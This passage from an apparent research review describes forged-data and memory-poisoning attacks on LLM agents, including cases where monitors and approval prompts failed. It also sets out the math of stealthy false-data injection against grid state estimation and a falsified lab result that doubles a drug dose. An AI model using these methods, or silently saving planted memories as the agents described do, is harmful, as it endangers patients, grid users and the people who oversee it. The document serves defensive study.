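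Choi and colleagues express the difference between the two kinds of attack in a formula. In simplified notation, $M$ is the model's output, $I$ the instructions, $T$ the trusted data (such as sender fields), $U$ the untrusted data (such as the body of an email) and $a$ the attacker's text, which always enters through $U$. A planted instruction succeeds when the model behaves as if $a$ belonged to the instructions:

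$$M(I,\; T,\; U + a) \approx M(I + a,\; T,\; U)$$

Forged data succeed when the model behaves as if $a$ belonged to the trusted data:

$$M(I,\; T,\; U + a) \approx M(I,\; T + a,\; U)$$

In the second case the agent still carries out the user's task, but uses the attacker's data. Defences that stop the agent from following instructions hidden in data do not address this.

The researchers first tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without any agent software. Forged entries in structured records such as emails and calendars fooled them in 31% to 43% of cases, and forged web page elements did so in 33% to 100%. The researchers then ran 108 forged-data attacks against the GPT-5.2 agent that had resisted nearly all the planted instructions, and 49.1% succeeded.

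A filter for incoming text, Llama Prompt Guard 2, detected none of the 108. A second model that checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request let 94 through and referred 14 to a person. In 13 of those 14 cases it gave an unrelated reason, which could have sent the reviewer looking in the wrong place. Other defences did better, at very different costs:

| Defence | Forged-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed when not under attack |
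|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes in field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules restricting the agent's actions (Progent) | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of where data came from (CaMeL Strict) | 0% | 36.5% |

Strict tracking labels each piece of data with where it came from and blocks actions that depend on untrusted data. It stopped every attack, but the agent lost the ability to complete more than half of the ordinary tasks it could do before. In a hospital, this would mean that the agent repeatedly blocked legitimate actions.

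Random codes add little overhead and prevent most forgeries of a particular field, because attackers cannot guess them. Most attacks that still worked added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a payment in a list of transactions to be totalled. The agent counted the item even though its code was wrong. An agent totalling the generating capacity due to be out of service next week could make the same mistake.

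Choi and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on the commercial coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one demonstration, a comment on a software project appeared to come from the project's maintainer, and the agents proposed to run the command it contained. In another, the description of a proposed code change included a forged record of a tool call returning harmless-looking code. The agents treated the change as already reviewed and moved to accept it without fetching the real code, which was malicious.

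All three products asked the user for approval first, but the explanation they showed was based on the same misreading, so the user saw a sensible reason to agree. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports. The researchers did not test hospital or grid software, but patient records and outage requests also combine names, dates and sources with free text that many people can write.

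### Memories that outlast the message

If an agent saves false information from an email to its persistent memory, the effect can continue after someone deletes the email.

The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack in which a single email can make a personal assistant save a false note without mentioning it in its reply. Researchers trained a model to write these emails. In one test case, the note raised the user's daily limit on the payment service Zelle to $10,000. The attack counted as successful if the assistant saved the note, did not mention it in its reply and gave a different answer in a later session. Across 56 test cases in which the assistant checked email in the background, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of runs with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, using GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% of runs with an assistant built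 on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The attack generally worked less well when the user could see the reply. The tests began with the email already in the inbox, so they did not measure how many such emails a spam filter would stop. OpenClaw loads its core notes at the start of every session, so a false note among them is loaded even if it does not resemble the user's next question.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) studied false memories about the user that an assistant picks up from a document, web page or code repository, and which can lie dormant across several conversations. In tests where agents searched their memory and carried out actions, they retrieved the false memory for 94% to 98% of tasks related to it and 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. When agents retrieved the memory for a related task, those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in 60% of cases and those running Gemini 3.1 in 89%. When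 a separate memory manager handled retrieval, the complete attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model, and at most 5% of unrelated ones.

The same researchers tried 25 attacks by hand on the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and each assistant saved the false memory in 24 of them. They had picked attacks that had already worked in the main experiment, so 24 out of 25 is not a general success rate. Still, the products' own safeguards did not stop these attacks. Microsoft (2026) has observed companies trying to make several commercial assistants save memories that favour those companies.

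### MINJA and the attempt to repeat it

When several people share an agent, as hospital staff might, they also share its memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how one user could mislead the others just by asking the agent questions. The attack, MINJA, targets agents that save past questions with the reasoning that answered them, and later retrieve those similar to a new question as examples.

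The attacker asks about patient A and includes misleading hints that lead the agent to reason that A's data are now stored under patient B's number. The agent saves the question and its reasoning as an example. Over several questions, the attacker removes the hints until the saved question looks like one any doctor might ask. When a doctor later asks about patient A, the agent may retrieve the saved example, repeat its reasoning and return patient B's prescriptions.

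The first version of the paper reported that over 95% of attempts to inject a false record succeeded, and that over 70% of attacks then produced the wrong result on most datasets. A later version gives averages of 98.2% and 76.8%. The tests covered agents for health records, online shopping and general questions, which used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, now old models. Dong and colleagues assume that all users share one memory. If each user had a separate memory, the attacker would first have to get into the victim's account.

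These tests mostly began with little or nothing in memory, which is unrealistic for an agent that a hospital has used for months. In January 2026, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), repeated the attack on a health-record agent and varied what was already there. Six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient, were enough to make it fail almost every time:

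| Share of attacks that succeeded | Empty memory | Six legitimate entries, three retrieved | Six legitimate entries, ten retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6.67% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.94% | 0% | 27.27% |

The two models resisted the attack for different reasons. With GPT-4o-mini, the false entries reached the context much less often because the genuine questions about the patient were a closer match. Llama accepted nearly all of the false entries but followed the correct examples beside them. The last column shows that this protection was fragile. When the agent retrieved ten entries instead of three, it retrieved more false ones along with the genuine ones. The attacker also asked four misleading questions in those runs instead of two, but that change alone made little difference.

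Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would rarely succeed in a real hospital because its systems may hold millions of records. Their experiment is too small to support that, since it used one pair of patients, one question about the length of a stay in intensive care, and two small models. They report using 50 wordings of the attack, but 6.67% and 52.94% of 50 are not whole numbers, so they must have left out some runs or counted them differently. A few records about the right patient might also help more than millions about other patients, and an agent may have no earlier entries about someone admitted that morning.

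The result is still a useful correction to MINJA's headline figures because it shows how much they depended on an empty memory, but it doesn't mean the memory can be left unguarded. When the same team had Gemini 2.0 Flash score new entries for trustworthiness, it gave 54 poisoned entries the maximum score.

### Larger tests on newer models

A false memory steers an agent only if the agent saves it, retrieves it during a later task and then acts on it. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured each of these steps separately in five memory systems, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They added poisoned text to a single tool result in the first session and then let the agent carry on with ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks.

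Four of the five systems saved at least part of the false information almost every time. What happened next varied widely. These are the results for poisoned text that another model had refined for each memory system:

| Memory system | Later tasks in which the agent retrieved the false entry | Share of those in which it acted on the entry | Share of all later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 93% | 47% | 44% |
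| Letta | 72% | 64% | 46% |
| Memora | 93% | 32% | 30% |
| Mem0 | 72% | 29% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 31% | 30% | 9% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Graphiti did best because its searches return short statements about how things are related, which often left out the poisoned part of the record. Without the refinement, the attacks affected 8% to 21% of later tasks.

The researchers also tested longer runs that mixed all four kinds of task, with about 48 earlier conversations already in memory before the attack. As in the re-test of MINJA, this weakened the attack in every system. It no longer affected any tasks in Letta, and it affected between 1.5% and 5.3% of tasks in the other four systems. But because each run included many tasks, the agent using Memora, which had the 5.3% rate, still carried out the attacker's aim at least once in 45% of runs. A hospital agent that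 handles hundreds of requests a day could cause harm even at a rate of 1.5%.

### Delayed effects and copies

A tester who checks the agent right after it reads the poisoned text may see nothing wrong. Under the refined attacks in *MemoryDojo*, the agent misbehaved more often in later tasks than in the session that contained the poisoned text, with all five memory systems. With A-MEM, one of the five, it misbehaved in 19% of the sessions that contained the poisoned text and 44% of the later tasks.

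Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina studied this delay in 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. The colleague describes four types of attack in an article on the technology site Stuff: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Backdoor and slow-drift attacks could pass evaluations that judged each step separately, and became visible only in later interactions. Some attacks made the agent's behaviour look worse at one stage and better at the next before they took effect, so a reviewer who saw the improvement might close the case too early.

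The article gives no success rates for the four types. The researchers constructed all the attacks themselves, so the study cannot show how common such attacks are. It still supports testing an agent over a series of tasks, including tasks that come long after the suspicious input.

Checking each note as the agent saves it has a similar weakness. *MemPoison* (Gao et al., 2026) found that such checks admit harmless-looking records that do damage later, either when a trigger appears or when the agent retrieves several of them together. For example, one note might claim that a certain meter has read 5% high since its last service, and another might tell the agent to correct for known meter errors. Each note is reasonable by itself, but if the first is false, together they lead the agent to adjust accurate readings downward.

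False memories can also multiply, because an agent that acts on one may record what it did and so create a second entry with the same false content. In the refined *MemoryDojo* attacks, between 37% and 63% of the tasks that retrieved false information retrieved at least one such copy. Deleting only the original entry would have left these copies in memory. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that several matching entries may also make a false rule look like an established one.

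Their experiment followed copies within one agent's memory. False information can also spread between agents that share a memory or send each other messages. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which malicious instructions passed between agents by both routes. Because those experiments used instructions, it is much less clear how far a plain false fact would spread among the agents of a hospital or a control room.

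An agent that can look things up is harder to mislead. In *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, a Stanford student project, Arora and Menon trained an attacker that became good at planting believable memories and getting the agent to retrieve them. The agent often still answered correctly because it could check the true value with a tool. This check fails if the attacker has also altered the tool's source.

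## How can false measurements mislead grid balancing and dispatch without raising an alarm?

In a control room, the tools an agent would use to check a measurement usually rely on the same telemetry as the measurement itself. The grid's control software has long depended on that telemetry too. False measurements can therefore mislead the controller that balances supply and demand, the software that calculates dispatch, and an agent that advises on either. Some trigger no alarm because the alarms mostly compare measurements with one another.

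### How an area keeps supply and demand in balance

All the power plants in a large interconnected grid run in step, at a frequency of about 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. Frequency falls when plants supply less power than customers use, and rises when they supply more. Several operators usually share one grid, and each balances its own area and exchanges power with its neighbours over tie lines.

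Each operator tracks its balance with a single number, the area control error (ACE). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the continent's reliability standards for high-voltage grids, and NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) explains the calculation. Without two small corrections, it is:

$$\text{ACE} = (NI_A - NI_S) - 10B\,(F_A - F_S)$$

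- $NI_A$ is the actual net interchange, which is the power flowing out of the area over all its tie lines minus the power flowing in, in megawatts (MW).
- $NI_S$ is the scheduled net interchange, which follows from the area's sales and purchases.
- $F_A$ and $F_S$ are the actual and scheduled frequency, in hertz.
- $B$ is the frequency bias, the help an area owes the rest of the grid when frequency is off. It is a negative number in MW per 0.1 hertz, and the 10 converts it to MW per hertz.

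NERC gives the example of an area with a bias of −50 that is buying 300 MW. If 310 MW flows in and frequency is 60.01 hertz, ACE is (−310 + 300) − 10 × (−50) × 0.01, or −5 MW, so the area should generate 5 MW more.

Automatic generation control, the software that acts on ACE, lowers the output of power plants when ACE is positive and raises it when ACE is negative. It recalculates ACE at least every six seconds, mostly from telemetry. According to NERC's *White Paper on the Calculation of Reporting ACE* (2015), operators throughout the world use this kind of control.

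### A tie-line reading that is 100 megawatts too high

Suppose an area exports 300 MW to a single neighbour and frequency is 60 hertz, both as scheduled. Someone then alters the telemetry so that the control centre receives a value of 400 MW. The second term of the formula, the frequency term, is zero, so ACE equals the false 100 MW. The controller then cuts 100 MW of generation that customers need.

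| | True export | Export shown in the control centre | ACE shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 300 MW | 300 MW | 0 |
| Just after the change | 300 MW | 400 MW | +100 MW |
| After the controller has acted | about 200 MW | about 300 MW | about 0 |

The display looks the same in the last row as in the first. An alarm for a large ACE might sound briefly during the change, or not at all if the attacker raised the reading slowly enough for the controller to keep up.

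Frequency then falls slightly across the whole grid, and power plants in other areas automatically produce more to supply the missing power. If a fall of 0.1 hertz draws a response of 2,000 MW from the whole grid, 100 MW lowers the frequency by only 0.005 hertz. Frequency varies all the time, so nobody is likely to react to a dip that small. But this dip persists, and its effect accumulates. NERC describes how coordinators compare a clock driven by the grid's frequency with official time. At 0.005 hertz below schedule, that clock loses 3 seconds in ten hours. In the eastern United States, an error of 10 seconds, which would take about 33 hours to build up, can prompt a correction. Operators could tell from the drift that something in the grid was wrong, but not whose reading had caused it.

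Operators could locate the error by checking the neighbour's value for the same line. If the neighbour receives the true flow of 200 MW while the exporting area receives 300 MW, a phone call between the control rooms will reveal the difference. However, the two values often come from one meter. NERC's *BAL-005-1*, the standard for this calculation, requires neighbouring operators to take their fast tie-line readings from a common source. This prevents disputes, but the neighbour's value is independent evidence only if the tampering happened after the data left that source.

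If someone alters the shared meter itself, both areas receive the same false reading of 400 MW, which is 100 MW above schedule. The exporting area cuts generation by 100 MW, and the importing area raises it by 100 MW. These changes cancel out, so frequency stays on schedule. The two control rooms' readings also match, even though the importing area is now generating too much and the exporting area too little.

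The standard also requires neighbours to agree on how much energy crossed the line each hour. NERC's *Technical Rationale BAL-005-1* (2020) explains that operators need these hourly totals to find and correct errors in the fast readings. In this example, the fast readings would add up to about 300 megawatt-hours, while the agreed total would be about 200. Comparing the two exposes the error, but this can take up to an hour and won't work if the attacker has also altered the hourly values.

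One of the corrections left out of the formula above lets operators compensate for metering errors. NERC expects this term to be very small or zero. Anyone able to set it to −100 MW would produce the same false ACE without touching a meter, so operators should log and review changes to it as carefully as changes to the meter.

### The frozen measurements of January 2019

A technical fault in Europe showed how long a real controller can act on false tie-line data. Measurements on four lines between the German operator TenneT and the Austrian operator APG froze, so the controllers for TenneT's area and for Germany as a whole kept using outdated values. Frequency across continental Europe averaged 0.03 hertz too low from 9 to 11 January 2019, according to *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019) by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators. ENTSO-E's investigators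 later traced the start of the deviation to 13:25 on 9 January.

On the evening of 10 January, more than a day later, the readings were still frozen when frequency also shifted at the top of the hour, as it often does in Europe when many plants change their output to follow a new schedule. Together, the two deviations pushed frequency into the alert range for nine seconds. Reserve plants across the continent responded, as did industrial customers in France who had agreed to have their supply interrupted. ENTSO-E (2019) stated in its announcement of the report that the electricity supply was never in danger.

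ENTSO-E mainly recommended reducing the hourly deviations, which have become larger and more frequent. Eurelectric (2019), the European electricity industry association, objected that the frozen measurements were the actual cause and the hourly deviation had only made the problem worse. Eurelectric had an interest in the answer, since it suspected the report was blaming the market. Still, its explanation fits the sequence of events better, because hourly deviations happen regularly without such a result.

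ENTSO-E's *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations* later reviewed this type of fault. It found that such deviations are usually small and harmless alone but can contribute to a larger problem if they coincide with a big outage, and it describes measures to prevent, detect and resolve them. The 2019 fault coincided with the hourly deviation by chance, but an attacker could time one deliberately.

### How state estimation catches one false reading

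The ACE calculation has few other readings with which to compare a tie-line value. State estimation combines many measurements that partly overlap, which lets bad-data detection look for contradictions. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, set out the standard method. In its simplified, linear form, it assumes that

$$z = Hx + e$$

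- $z$ is the list of $m$ measurements, such as the power flow on each line.
- $x$ is the list of $n$ unknown numbers that describe the state of the grid. In the linear form, these are voltage angles, and the differences between them determine how power flows.
- $H$ is a table of numbers that converts any state into the measurements it would produce. It depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties.
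- $e$ is the measurement error.

The software looks for the state that fits the measurements best, and gives accurate meters more weight than inaccurate ones. This weighted least-squares estimate is

$$\hat{x} = (H^{\top} W H)^{-1} H^{\top} W z$$

where $W$ contains the weight of each meter, $1/\sigma_i^2$, and $\sigma_i$ is that meter's typical error. The residual $r = z - H\hat{x}$ is the difference between what the meters reported and what they should have reported if the estimate were right. Bad-data detection adds up the squared residuals, each divided by the meter's typical squared error:

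$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{r_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

If the errors are random and normally distributed, $J$ follows a chi-square distribution with $m - n$ degrees of freedom. Operators can then choose a threshold that genuine data exceed, for example, only 1% of the time.

Suppose three equally accurate meters measure the same flow, which is really 100 MW, and each has a typical error of 5 MW. There is one unknown, so the best estimate is the average of the three readings. With two degrees of freedom, the 1% threshold for $J$ is 9.2. Leaving out random noise, the test gives these results:

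| Readings (MW) | Estimate (MW) | Residuals (MW) | $J$ | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | No |
| 130, 100, 100 | 110 | 20, −10, −10 | 24 | Yes |
| 130, 130, 100 | 120 | 10, 10, −20 | 24 | Yes |
| 130, 130, 130 | 130 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | No |

If one reading is false, the alarm sounds and the false meter has the largest residual, so the software can discard that reading and recalculate, which returns the estimate to 100 MW. With two false readings, the alarm still sounds, but the accurate meter has the largest residual. Software that discards its reading will estimate 130 MW, and the remaining readings will agree. Engineers knew long before 2009 that related errors could make a good meter look faulty, and they developed better methods for deciding which readings to remove. Liu and colleagues point out that all of these methods still start with the same test for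 whether anything is wrong.

With three false readings, that test finds nothing. The meters agree perfectly, and the estimate is 30 MW too high.

### Why coordinated changes leave no residual

Liu and colleagues showed that the same thing can happen in a grid of any size. Suppose an attacker wants to shift the estimated state by $c$ and adds $a = Hc$ to the measurements. Because $Hc$ is exactly what the meters would have reported if the state really had changed by $c$, the new estimate is $\hat{x} + c$. The residual becomes

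$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

which is the residual from before the attack. If the original measurements passed the test, so do the altered ones, however large $c$ is. In the example, $H$ is a column of three ones, $c$ is 30 MW, and $a$ adds 30 MW to every meter.

Bad-data detection tests whether the measurements are consistent with a single state of the grid. Measurements altered in this way pass because they fit a possible state, even though it differs from the grid's actual state. A stricter threshold would not help, because the attack does not increase $J$.

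The false estimate then feeds into dispatch. Suppose the line in the example can safely carry 120 MW. If the software estimates a flow of 130 MW, it may cut output from cheap power plants to relieve an overload that does not exist. The error would be more dangerous if the line actually carried 130 MW and three false readings of 100 MW hid the overload. An agent asked whether the line could carry more power would then answer yes and could cite the state estimate as evidence.

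Liu and colleagues tested how many meters an attacker would need to control in standard simulated grids. The largest had 300 buses (the points where lines, plants and customers connect) and 1,122 meters. In most cases, the attacker needed 10 meters to change one chosen quantity by a chosen amount. At the weakest point of the grid, 4 meters were enough for an attack. An attacker who controlled a random set of meters, rather than the most useful ones, needed 30% to 70% of them for a reasonable chance of success.

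They also proved that an attacker who controls any $m - n + 1$ meters can always find a combination that passes. That number is 3 for the three meters on one line and 824 for the 300-bus grid, which has 299 unknowns.

A defender can use the same algebra to choose which meters to protect. If the protected meters alone are enough to determine the whole state, any change to the others will contradict them. This rules out exact attacks of this kind, although an attacker could still hide a small change in the measurement noise.

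### Where few measurements check one another

For detecting a false reading, the number of meters in a grid matters less than how many overlap at each point. Suppose one meter's reading rises by 100 MW while the others stay the same. If three equally accurate meters measure the flow, that meter's residual, the gap between its reading and the estimate, grows by 67 MW. With two meters, it grows by 50 MW. A lone meter's residual is always zero because the estimate equals its reading.

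High-voltage transmission grids tend to have many redundant measurements. The 300-bus test grid has nearly four measurements for every unknown, although its weakest points have far fewer. Distribution networks, which carry power the last few kilometres to customers, have very few sensors, so the estimator fills the gaps with forecasts of each customer's consumption. Because these forecasts can easily be wrong by 30%, the estimator gives them little weight, which leaves almost nothing to outweigh a precise reading from a solar installation.

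*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) measured this effect in a simulated distribution network. When a solar system's reported output changed by 100 kilowatts, typically only 1 kilowatt appeared in the residual, and the estimate absorbed the rest. Solar telemetry is also relatively exposed because it often reaches the utility through an inverter manufacturer's cloud service or an aggregator, a company that manages many small installations together. Xia cites a 2025 study by the security firm Forescout that disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in the inverters and cloud platforms of three major vendors.

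### False telemetry on a solar-rich feeder

Xia used this network to test a safeguard that several developers have proposed for grid agents. The agent suggests an action, which goes ahead only if a separate power-flow calculation predicts that it would keep the grid within its limits. But if the agent and the calculation both start from the same false state estimate, both can be wrong.

The test network was a standard simulated feeder (a line that supplies one district) with 123 buses, to which Xia added 26 solar systems with a combined capacity of 8.13 MW. Groups of two to five solar systems that the operator had told to limit their output sent requests to export more. Too much solar power can raise the local voltage above the limit of 105% of its nominal value. Xia used one simulation as the true grid and another as the operator's model of it, to compare what the operator approved with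 what would really have happened.

Xia adjusted all 1,654 requests so that the true voltage would be just above the limit, at 105.05% to 106.5%, in about half the cases and just below it in the rest. The check consisted of a power-flow calculation, the chi-square test and a test of the largest single residual. With honest data, it approved only 3% of the unsafe requests and rejected only 3% of the safe ones.

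In the main attack, the adversary controlled the telemetry from all 26 solar systems. The check then approved 95% of the 147 unsafe requests, whereas with unaltered data it would have rejected 99% of them. The chi-square statistic rose by a median of 0.9, but it would typically have had to rise by about 30 to trigger the alarm. The largest change to any reported voltage was typically 0.53%, compared with ordinary sensor noise of 0.3%, so an operator looking at the individual readings would probably not have noticed anything odd either.

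Adding a safety margin made the check reject many safe requests. Xia tested this against an adversary that knew the margin and aimed just inside it. When the check rejected anything predicted to come within 0.5% of the limit, it still approved 71% of the unsafe requests under attack, and it rejected 51% of the safe ones when there was no attack. A margin of 1% cut the unsafe approvals to 22% but rejected every safe request.

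Bad-data detection worked much better when some of the solar telemetry had not been manipulated. When the adversary controlled only the systems that made the request, the check approved 39% of the unsafe requests. Without the two bad-data tests, it would have approved 97%. The tests are worth keeping, even though they failed against an adversary who controlled the whole channel.

These figures come from deliberately difficult cases, in which every request was close enough to the limit for a small shift in the estimate to change the decision. Changing the decision on a request far from the limit would require a much larger shift, which would be more likely to trigger an alarm. Most of the violations would also have been small, with only 35 of the 147 unsafe requests exceeding the limit by more than 0.5%. The experiment shows a safety check failing, but not a blackout. Xia also found that a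 check using separate smart-meter readings blocked nearly all the unsafe requests under this attack.

### Wrong records can have the same effect

The table $H$ comes from the utility's own records, which are often wrong without anyone's intending it. A record might place a solar system on the wrong phase, meaning the wrong one of the three wires that carry power along the feeder. The power-flow calculation then adds the solar output to the wrong wire and underestimates the voltage on the right one. Xia tested six such errors with honest telemetry:

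| What was false | Unsafe requests approved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% |
| Telemetry from all solar systems | 95% |
| Telemetry from the requesting systems only | 39% |
| Record of which phase a solar system is on | 42% |
| Record of a line's electrical resistance to flow (impedance) | 24% |
| Reported setting of a voltage regulator | 14% |
| Record of an inverter's automatic voltage control | 12% |
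| Record of whether a capacitor is on | 0% |
| Record of which switches are closed | 0% |

A single wrong phase label was about as harmful as an attack through the requesting systems' telemetry. The bad-data tests caught the errors in the last two rows because a wrong switch or a large capacitor changes many readings at once. But until someone corrected the records, the alarms also blocked 57% of safe requests with the capacitor error and all of them with the switch error. Staff who need to keep the network running might be tempted to override a check that rejects everything.

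Xia notes that a malicious change to a record and an accidental one look the same in the data, so an engineer who finds a wrong phase label cannot tell from the estimate whether a colleague made a typing error or an intruder edited the database. An intruder with access to the records would also not need to send false telemetry.

### What the attacker has to know and control

The attack has two demanding requirements, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker must know $H$, which means knowing how the grid is connected and the properties of its lines. Utilities normally keep this information secret, though some of it is available from public or commercial sources. The attacker must also be able to change the chosen measurements before the state estimator uses them, either at the meters or on the way to the control centre. On a transmission grid, this could mean altering data from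 several substations at once.

Xia's adversary has even greater advantages. It knows the operator's model and all the measurements, and it can change the telemetry of every solar installation at once. Changing all the telemetry is plausible if the data all pass through one cloud service. On a feeder with several brands of inverter, the attacker might have to break into several services, and the 39% result would then be the better guide.

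Recent research has weakened the first requirement. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) simulates an attacker who has no map of the grid and knows nothing about the operator's software. The attacker sees only the present and past readings of the sensors it has compromised, and uses them to train a machine-learning model on how the readings normally vary together. The simulation used the 300-bus test grid with sensors at 87 buses, and the attacker controlled between 10% and 100% of the sensors.

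On average, 83% of the altered measurements passed the chi-square test, and 82% passed even with only 10% of the sensors. An attacker's ignorance of the grid is therefore less of a protection than the original theory suggested, though it still helps, because an attack based on exact knowledge of $H$ would leave the residual unchanged. Islam and colleagues set the test so that about 5% of genuine measurements would trigger it. With hourly measurements, a day of genuine data would cause about one alarm, and a day of this attack about four. A control room that counted its alarms would have reason to investigate, but might not if it dismissed each one separately.

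Some other attack methods failed when the attacker controlled only some of the sensors. One of the seven that Islam and colleagues tested for comparison passed the chi-square test 96% of the time when the attacker controlled every sensor, but never with partial access, because the false readings conflicted with those from the uncompromised sensors.

Some changes in the state of a grid barely affect any of its measurements. In *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied how an attacker who finds such a change can shift the estimated state substantially with alterations about as small as ordinary noise. They call this a worst case because their attacker has a large store of normal measurements to learn from and can change any value. They expect the attack to work less well with fewer data, access to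 only some meters, or a grid whose behaviour has changed since the attacker collected the data. They also argue that AI used in forecasting and dispatch could help attackers, because it keeps moving the grid to new operating points and makes small false changes look normal.

### How well the simulations represent a control room

All of these attack results come from simulated grids. *GenAI-FDIA* (Razzaque and Hira, 2026) explains that recordings from real grids were unavailable because utilities treat them as commercially confidential. It compares 20 AI models that generate false measurements. On a 14-bus grid, measurements from every model passed the residual test at least 87% of the time. A detector that had learned how readings normally change over time caught nearly all the attacks on two of the three test grids but missed up to 93.5% on the third.

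Razzaque and Hira used a much more lenient residual test than the textbook version. On the 30-bus grid, where the chi-square distribution has 42 degrees of freedom, a 1% threshold would be about 66. They instead derived a threshold of about 330,000 from the simulated data, which suggests that even the unaltered data fitted the linear model poorly. Measurements that passed their test might therefore still fail a well-calibrated one in a control room.

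Errors like this can easily go unnoticed in simulations. Razzaque and Hira found that earlier studies of the 30-bus grid had reported success rates above 90% after comparing normal measurements in one unit with attacks in another. The resulting mismatch in scale, a factor of about 1,600, made the alarm threshold meaningless.

They also tried to measure how much an attacker gains from knowing the grid, but the results are hard to interpret. They write in their summary that limited knowledge made the attacks less stealthy, but in their detailed results the generated attacks became less like the reference attacks as the attacker's knowledge increased. Islam and colleagues provide clearer evidence, since their attacker had no grid model and the operator used the full nonlinear estimator.

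### From a false estimate to a wrong dispatch

A large error in the estimate does not always cause a large error in dispatch. In the simulations by Islam and colleagues, the absolute errors in estimated demand at the individual buses added up to about 4,110 MW, or 22% of all demand. Most of these errors cancelled out because the attack made demand look too high at some buses and too low at others. The error in total demand, which would determine how much power the operator ordered next, averaged about 15 MW in either direction. That is less than 0.1% of the total, and ordinary forecast errors are usually much larger.

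This attack would therefore hardly disturb the balance between supply and demand. It would mainly put roughly 2,000 MW of demand in the wrong places on the operator's map. Dispatch software uses that map to decide which plants can run without overloading a line, so it could approve generation that the real lines could not carry. Islam and colleagues did not simulate the resulting dispatch decisions, so it is unclear how often a line would overload, or whether its protective equipment would disconnect it first.

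## How can an altered record lead clinical decision support to wrong advice?

Doctors use creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, to judge kidney function and to set the doses of many drugs. A hospital typically has one creatinine result per blood sample, and no other number has to match it. A false result therefore only has to look plausible to change the dose, whereas a false reading on a transmission grid usually has to agree with several other meters.

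### Where the result can change

Suppose an analyser measures 2.4 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre (mg/dL), but the model that advises on the dose receives 1.2. The value could have changed at any of four points:

| Point in the chain | How 2.4 could become 1.2 | What protects the value there |
|---|---|---|
| Analyser to laboratory system | Someone alters the calibration or the transmitted result | Often just the laboratory's own network, because older protocols for this link do not authenticate the sender |
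| Interface message to the patient record | Someone alters the message or a translation rule in the interface software | Encryption, if the hospital has added it |
| Patient record | Someone enters a false correction or edits the database | Logins and audit logs |
| Model input | The software picks up an old result, or a figure quoted in a letter | No messaging standard covers this step |

HL7 version 2, a message format from the late 1980s, still carries most laboratory results inside hospitals. It specifies where the value, unit, normal range and warning flag belong, but relies on the network to establish who sent the message. FHIR, a newer standard from the same organisation, works over web connections. Its specification calls for encryption and access control, but makes provenance records and digital signatures optional. DICOM, the standard for medical images, makes both encryption and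 signatures optional.

An encrypted connection lets the receiver confirm which computer sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, but it can't detect a value that was already wrong on the sending computer. The interface software also has to open each message to translate it, so the protection ends there and starts again on the next connection. A digital signature from the analyser could stay with the result all the way to the record. However, even a legitimate translation, such as converting 2.4 mg/dL to 212 micromoles per litre (the unit common in Europe), would invalidate the signature unless the hospital also kept the original.

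An AI assistant adds places where data pass between systems. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) models a hospital assistant that connects a web application, the patient records, outside resources and a language model. It maps threats onto eight security boundaries but finds that many attack paths run through a few shared points. For laboratory results, the interface software is probably one of those points, since most results pass through it.

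### One false result and a doubled dose

Consider a man of 75 who weighs 70 kilograms and has a blood clot in a leg vein. The Cockcroft-Gault formula estimates his creatinine clearance, the volume of blood his kidneys clear of creatinine each minute. For men, with weight in kilograms and creatinine in mg/dL, it is:

$$\text{clearance} = \frac{(140 - \text{age}) \times \text{weight}}{72 \times \text{creatinine}}$$

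A creatinine of 2.4 gives a clearance of 65 × 70 / (72 × 2.4), or 26 millilitres per minute (mL/min). A creatinine of 1.2 gives 53 mL/min. Both results are believable for a man of his age, but some drugs, including enoxaparin, need a lower dose when clearance is below 30 mL/min. Enoxaparin is an injected blood thinner that the kidneys help to remove. For a clot like his, the standard dose on the US prescribing label is 1 milligram per kilogram every 12 hours, reduced to the same amount once a day if clearance is below 30 mL/min.

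| | True creatinine, 2.4 mg/dL | Recorded creatinine, 1.2 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated clearance | 26 mL/min | 53 mL/min |
| Dose on the label | 70 mg once a day | 70 mg every 12 hours |
| Total per day | 70 mg | 140 mg |

The false result doubles his daily dose and raises his risk of serious bleeding. If instead the true value were 1.2 and the record showed 2.4, he would get half the standard dose, and the clot could grow or travel to his lungs.

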